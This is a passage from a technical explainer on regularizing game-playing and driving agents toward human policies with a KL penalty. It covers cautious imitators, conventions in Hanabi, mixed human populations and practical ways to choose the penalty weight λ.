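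Suppose people take an action one time in a million, but a clone trained on few examples of the situation assigns it a probability of 1%. An agent that always takes this action has a divergence of ln 100 ≈ 4.6 from the clone and ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 from people. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.1, the penalty for diverging from the clone is 0.46, which a large enough gain could outweigh. The penalty for diverging from the true human policy would be 1.38, more than any possible gain.

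The paper's remedy is a cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model of the person that remains plausible given the data. If the imitator is set to be cautious enough, penalizing the agent for deviating from it is guaranteed to restrict the agent at least as much as penalizing deviation from the person's own policy. The imitator's probabilities can add up to less than one, and it asks for human help with the remaining probability. In the extreme case, it gives every action a probability of zero, so the agent isn't allowed to take any action. People may also have to keep answering the imitator's requests for help indefinitely.

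This conflicts with the practical advice to spread an anchor's probability widely where data is scarce. A spread-out anchor keeps training updates stable, but it also lowers the penalty for unfamiliar actions.

KL divergence also doesn't account for the consequences of an action. Suppose an agent plays exactly like people for 59 moves and then takes an action that people choose 1% of the time. Its divergence averages only 0.08 per move, whether that action is an unusual hint or loses the game. The reward therefore has to separate the two cases. The reward in Hanabi can, but a driving reward that omits comfort and how nervous the car makes other people is less reliable. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021), a paper on robot learning, also notes that a KL penalty gives limited safety guarantees during training. If an agent must never take a certain action, it needs a separate rule against it.

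### Poor conventions and mixed populations

A human anchor may also preserve a convention that is worse than the alternatives. But when an agent joins an existing group, the main obstacle to switching is usually that everyone else follows the convention. In the matching game, where a match on A is worth 1, a newcomer to a group that chooses A 99% of the time should switch to B only if a match on B is worth more than 99. An anchor penalty with λ = 0.1 raises that threshold to about 145 for an agent that must either always choose A or always choose B. In any realistic case, the agent would choose A with or without the anchor.

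The anchor matters more when many agents could switch to a new convention together, as a fleet of cars could. A designer can then reduce λ during training, which *Bayesian Controller Fusion* describes as important when the prior is far from optimal. Reducing λ also lets the agent drift from conventions that its human partners still use, so it suits cases where those partners can learn the new convention too.

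In Hanabi, at least, the human conventions themselves seem to reduce scores very little. Chirra and colleagues compared networks with and without an anchor based on the beginner-level H-group conventions, in teams of two to five players. The two-player networks without an anchor came from earlier work by Forkel and colleagues.

| Players | Self-play, no anchor | Self-play, anchor | With the convention bot, no anchor | With the convention bot, anchor |
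|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.48 | 24.28 | 4.41 | 21.97 |
| 3 | 24.66 | 24.38 | 7.18 | 22.91 |
| 4 | 24.54 | 24.14 | 8.85 | 22.28 |
| 5 | 23.70 | 23.16 | 11.94 | 20.03 |

Anchoring lowered self-play scores by 0.2 to 0.5 points and raised scores with the bot by 8 to 18 points. The bot averages only 21.05 with a copy of itself in two-player games, so the anchored network plays much better while following many of the same conventions. Most of the points people lose in Hanabi may therefore come from mistakes within their conventions, and an agent can avoid those mistakes without confusing anyone.

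A mixed population is harder to handle because the average of its members may match none of them. If a clone is evenly split between reading a colour hint as "play" and as "save", an agent that always follows one reading diverges from the clone by ln 2 ≈ 0.69, whichever reading it picks. The penalty for diverging therefore doesn't favour the reading that the agent's current partner uses.

Information about the partner can help. The challenge's proxies use the whole history of the game, Allie uses the players' ratings, and an instruction can name the convention. When designers know which groups an agent will meet, they can also fit an anchor to each. These remedies need either some moves to learn from or advance knowledge of the partner, so a first hint to a stranger will still sometimes fail.

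### Choosing λ

A designer can find a sensible range for λ before training. An agent prefers an action that people choose *k* times less often than the alternative once the action's advantage over that alternative exceeds λ ln *k*. In Hanabi, an estimation error of 0.2 points should not overturn a ten-to-one human preference, so λ should be at least 0.2/ln 10 ≈ 0.09. The agent should also be able to avoid a move that would lose 15 points, even if people choose it a hundred times as often as the alternative, so λ should be at most 15/ln 100 ≈ 3.3. These limits are in points, so if the training program rescales rewards, the designer has to convert them or find the range by experiment.

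The next step is to try several values within the range, each two or three times the last, and measure both score and prediction accuracy. The designer can drop any value that another beats on both measures. In piKL-SPARTA, this rules out λ = 0. In the eight-agent comparison, it rules out every λ below 0.13, because that value had the best average score and predicted people better than any weaker penalty did. The designer should repeat the check on fully trained agents, because agents with weak penalties keep drifting during training.

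The designer should compare the remaining values of λ by their scores with partners that played no part in training, including at least one not built by cloning. Accuracy alone is a worse test, because the most accurate clones were often the worst partners. The designer should also check how often teams fail completely. An average of 15 could come from consistently mediocre games or from a mix of excellent games and complete failures, and these cases require different values of λ.

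Some agents need more than one λ. Diplodocus used high values to predict what people would do and a low one to choose its own orders. A single value in between would have made its predictions less human-like and its play weaker.

People should make the final comparison, but they can't test a wide range of values. With scores as variable as those in the piKL3 trials, detecting a one-point difference takes about 500 games per agent, which limits most projects to two or three candidates. It may also be worth testing agents with partners who know their convention, since showing people the agent's instruction added almost 11 points in Hu and Sadigh's small trial.
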